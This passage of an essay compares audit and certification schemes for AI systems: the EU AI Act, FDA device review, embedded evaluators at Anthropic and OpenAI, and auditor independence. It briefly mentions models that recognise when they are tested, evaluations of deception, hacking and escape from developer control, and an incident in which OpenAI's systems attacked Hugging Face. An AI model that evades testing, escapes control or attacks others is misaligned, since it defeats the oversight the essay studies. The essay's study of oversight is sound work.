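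The 2024 Act exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, and gives those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify which systems benefit from this grace period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. Developers who follow the standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. Without them, each developer would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and then certify that it had achieved it. That is a good reason to wait, but people refused benefits in the meantime don't get the explanation the Act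 was meant to guarantee.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA has authorised well over 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most took the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk have a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval with stronger clinical evidence. The manufacturer pays for the studies and the FDA's fee, which was about $26,000 for a standard 510(k) application in the 2026 fiscal year. FDA staff can ask for more data, but the public usually sees only a summary.

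Clinical studies can provide the independent record that internet voting lacks, if researchers compare the device's answers with diagnoses from specialists who haven't seen those answers.

Under a 2016 law, some hospital software that advises doctors is exempt from this review, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often won't check the advice even when they can.

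Manufacturers also want to update their models after clearance. Since the end of 2022, American law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Suppose the maker of an eye-disease system plans to retrain it for a new camera. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 900 of 1,000 diseased eyes in fresh images. If it detects only 880, the maker can't release it under the plan. Such plans also remove one reason to use unapproved versions of a system, as some American jurisdictions did with voting software. But the maker runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't normally see the results before doctors start using the new version.

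After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. They can do this only if somebody notices that the device was at fault. Suppose clinics use the eye-disease system on 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. If it detects 92% of the diseased and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, it flags 1,820 people and misses 80 patients. If a new camera then lowers the detection rate to 80%, the system flags 1,700 people and misses 200 patients. A clinic could easily attribute the small drop in the number flagged to healthier patients. To find the 120 additional missed patients, somebody would have to re-examine people whom the system had cleared.

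The FDA can order studies of some devices after their release, but it doesn't routinely require this kind of check. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to get a nearly finished frontier model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such assessments of GPT-5, which covered abilities like deception and hacking.

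Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. In a recent incident, OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

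In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. These evaluators mainly study whether AI could escape its developers' control or cause a catastrophe, not whether a model decides benefit claims correctly. Their terms are still relevant because they show what access and publication rights outsiders can get when a company is free to refuse.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The company said it couldn't publish all the relevant evidence because some would help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices,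 on its equipment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
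| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in agreed sensitive categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | Confidential information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

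Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing.

All three can tell readers whether the company's restrictions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule on conversations with staff, which lets Apollo publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no record shows it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its findings.

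Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it doesn't meet the promise of employee-level access, and Transluce says the same of its own pilot. He also thinks Goodfire's role closely resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

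### What METR could and could not publish

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

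Access still made a difference, because without it nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the public and private versions of the company's document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

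METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's conclusions are only partly defensible, in the sense Appel and colleagues use for election results. Readers know what METR concluded and that it saw more evidence than they did, but they can't examine most of the evidence themselves.

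Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had recently written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under a stricter agreement, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But a right to veto can still influence what reviewers write, and readers can't tell whether it did.

### Access for the American government

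Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release so that it could examine them itself.

The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare argued in October that the result is a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework. The government can therefore withhold both its findings and the standard it applies.

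### Levels of assurance

A reader who hears that someone has "audited" an AI company can't tell how thoroughly the auditor checked. Accountants address this by distinguishing limited assurance, in which the auditor reports that nothing seemed wrong, from reasonable assurance, which takes much more work. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The levels run from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

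Grading audits would make it harder for a company to present a quick review as a thorough one. But for the benefits agency, a high grade would mean only that the auditor had good grounds for its conclusions, which might not cover the system's accuracy. If the auditor had examined only the vendor's security, claimants would still not know how often the system was wrong.

Auditors also need something definite to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing frontier AI is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers start making such claims so that evaluators can test them. Cotra's objection applies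 less to claims for benefits, because examiners already know how to decide a claim a second time.

### Six questions

The table compares the main schemes with a paper election, using the same six questions for each. The answers for the AI Act describe what it will require once its duties apply to uses such as benefits and credit.

| | Paper ballots, certified scanner and audit | EU AI Act, self-assessed uses | FDA review of devices | Embedded evaluators |
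|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it examine the product or the results? | Both | Mostly the product and the developer's procedures | The product, then reported harms | Models, training and company practices, with some records of real use |
| Does it establish that the certified version is the one running? | Not fully, but the audit doesn't depend on it | No, the developer vouches for it | Partly, through rules on changes and inspections | No, because nobody certifies a version |
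| Does it require a record the system did not make? | Yes, the ballots | No, only logs | Usually in studies before release, but not for each later patient | No, though evaluators see some company records |
| Does anyone sample live decisions and decide them again? | Yes | Not as a requirement | Not routinely | Not decisions about the public |
| Can an affected person prove an error? | A candidate can, with a recount | Sometimes, with the help of an explanation | Only through later medical evidence | No |
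| Is there a way to correct it? | Yes, a full hand count | Regulators can order changes to the system, but other laws govern the decision | A recall, but not always for the patient | The company decides |

On the first question, the American pre-release framework applies to the product, because the government sees the model before the public uses it. Outsiders can't answer most of the other questions until the administration publishes more.

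The lack of any requirement to re-decide live cases matters most. The AI Act will require developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, but it doesn't require a random sample. A vendor could count successful appeals instead. In the earlier example, the benefits agency wrongly refused 5,000 people and reversed 400 of those refusals on appeal. A vendor who counted the reversals would report an error rate of 0.4%, when the true rate was at least 5%. An audit of 299 random claims would find, on average, about 15 of the wrongful refusals.

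The right to an explanation could also help claimants contest some errors, if it gives them a specific reason for the decision. But the explanation the Act requires doesn't have to include the log or the file the system used, so a claimant may need data protection law to get them. The Act also leaves it to the agency or a regulator to find other people with the same problem.

Whether the certified version is running matters less if somebody checks the results through a hand count or nightly audits. But if a benefits agency relies on a certificate alone, a vendor that substitutes a cheaper model leaves the agency with no evidence that the system works.

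### Why regulators check products first

Regulators have good reason to examine a product before anyone uses it, because an audit of live decisions can find an error only after it has happened. Even if the nightly dice audit caught a fault within ten working days, the agency could already have wrongly refused 200 people. A laboratory that found the same fault beforehand would have spared them all. The argument is stronger when nobody can fully repair the harm, as with a missed cancer or a bombed building.

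One check before release can also serve every buyer, so 200 hospitals that use the same device don't each have to repeat the clinical study. Regulators look at a company's procedures because a company that tracks its versions and investigates complaints should make fewer mistakes in products the regulator never examines. And the developer usually knows its system better than any outsider could in a few weeks.

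These arguments support checking early, but they don't show that early checks are enough. Regulators monitor medicines after approval, for example, because trials miss rare side effects.

### When an approval misleads

Critics object that a weak check can be worse than none, because people stop looking for problems. This can happen even with an outside certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants under a quality system that the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved. The company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the company's implants.

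In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise inspections or test the devices. The certifier had examined a design and procedures, but the women needed to know what was in the implants they received. The EU now requires surprise visits to makers of such devices.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows that an audit can also be too easy to avoid. Since 2023, employers who use such tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. It doesn't measure whether the tool rejected the best candidate. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not all have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A job applicant who finds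 no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

### Who pays the examiner

American voting laboratories have a conflict of interest similar to that of the notified bodies, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the accredited laboratory that tests its system. In 2006 federal officials stopped Ciber, a company that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new ones. They had found that Ciber wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had done all the required tests. The public learned of this only in January 2007, after the midterm elections.

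The EAC now publishes laboratories' test reports, which makes careless work easier to spot. Paper ballots also limit the damage from poor testing, because people the manufacturer doesn't pay can count them afterwards. A claimant whose benefits depend on a self-assessed AI system has no equivalent protection unless someone decides claims again.

The embedded evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest if they take no fees, but they still depend on the company for access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. However, bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's statement that some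 of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Unlike bank examiners, whose findings are usually confidential, METR can publish its conclusions and reveal that the company removed evidence. But if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could keep using it.

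Governments could pay evaluators from public funds or collect the money from the whole industry. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

A field experiment on pollution in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, provides good evidence that this would help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories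 reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the money and how much from the repeated measurements. Those measurements were also easier to check than a judgment about an AI company's safety, because a technician could return to the same chimney and take another reading. The benefits agency could do much the same by giving an auditor's sample of claims to a second examiner.
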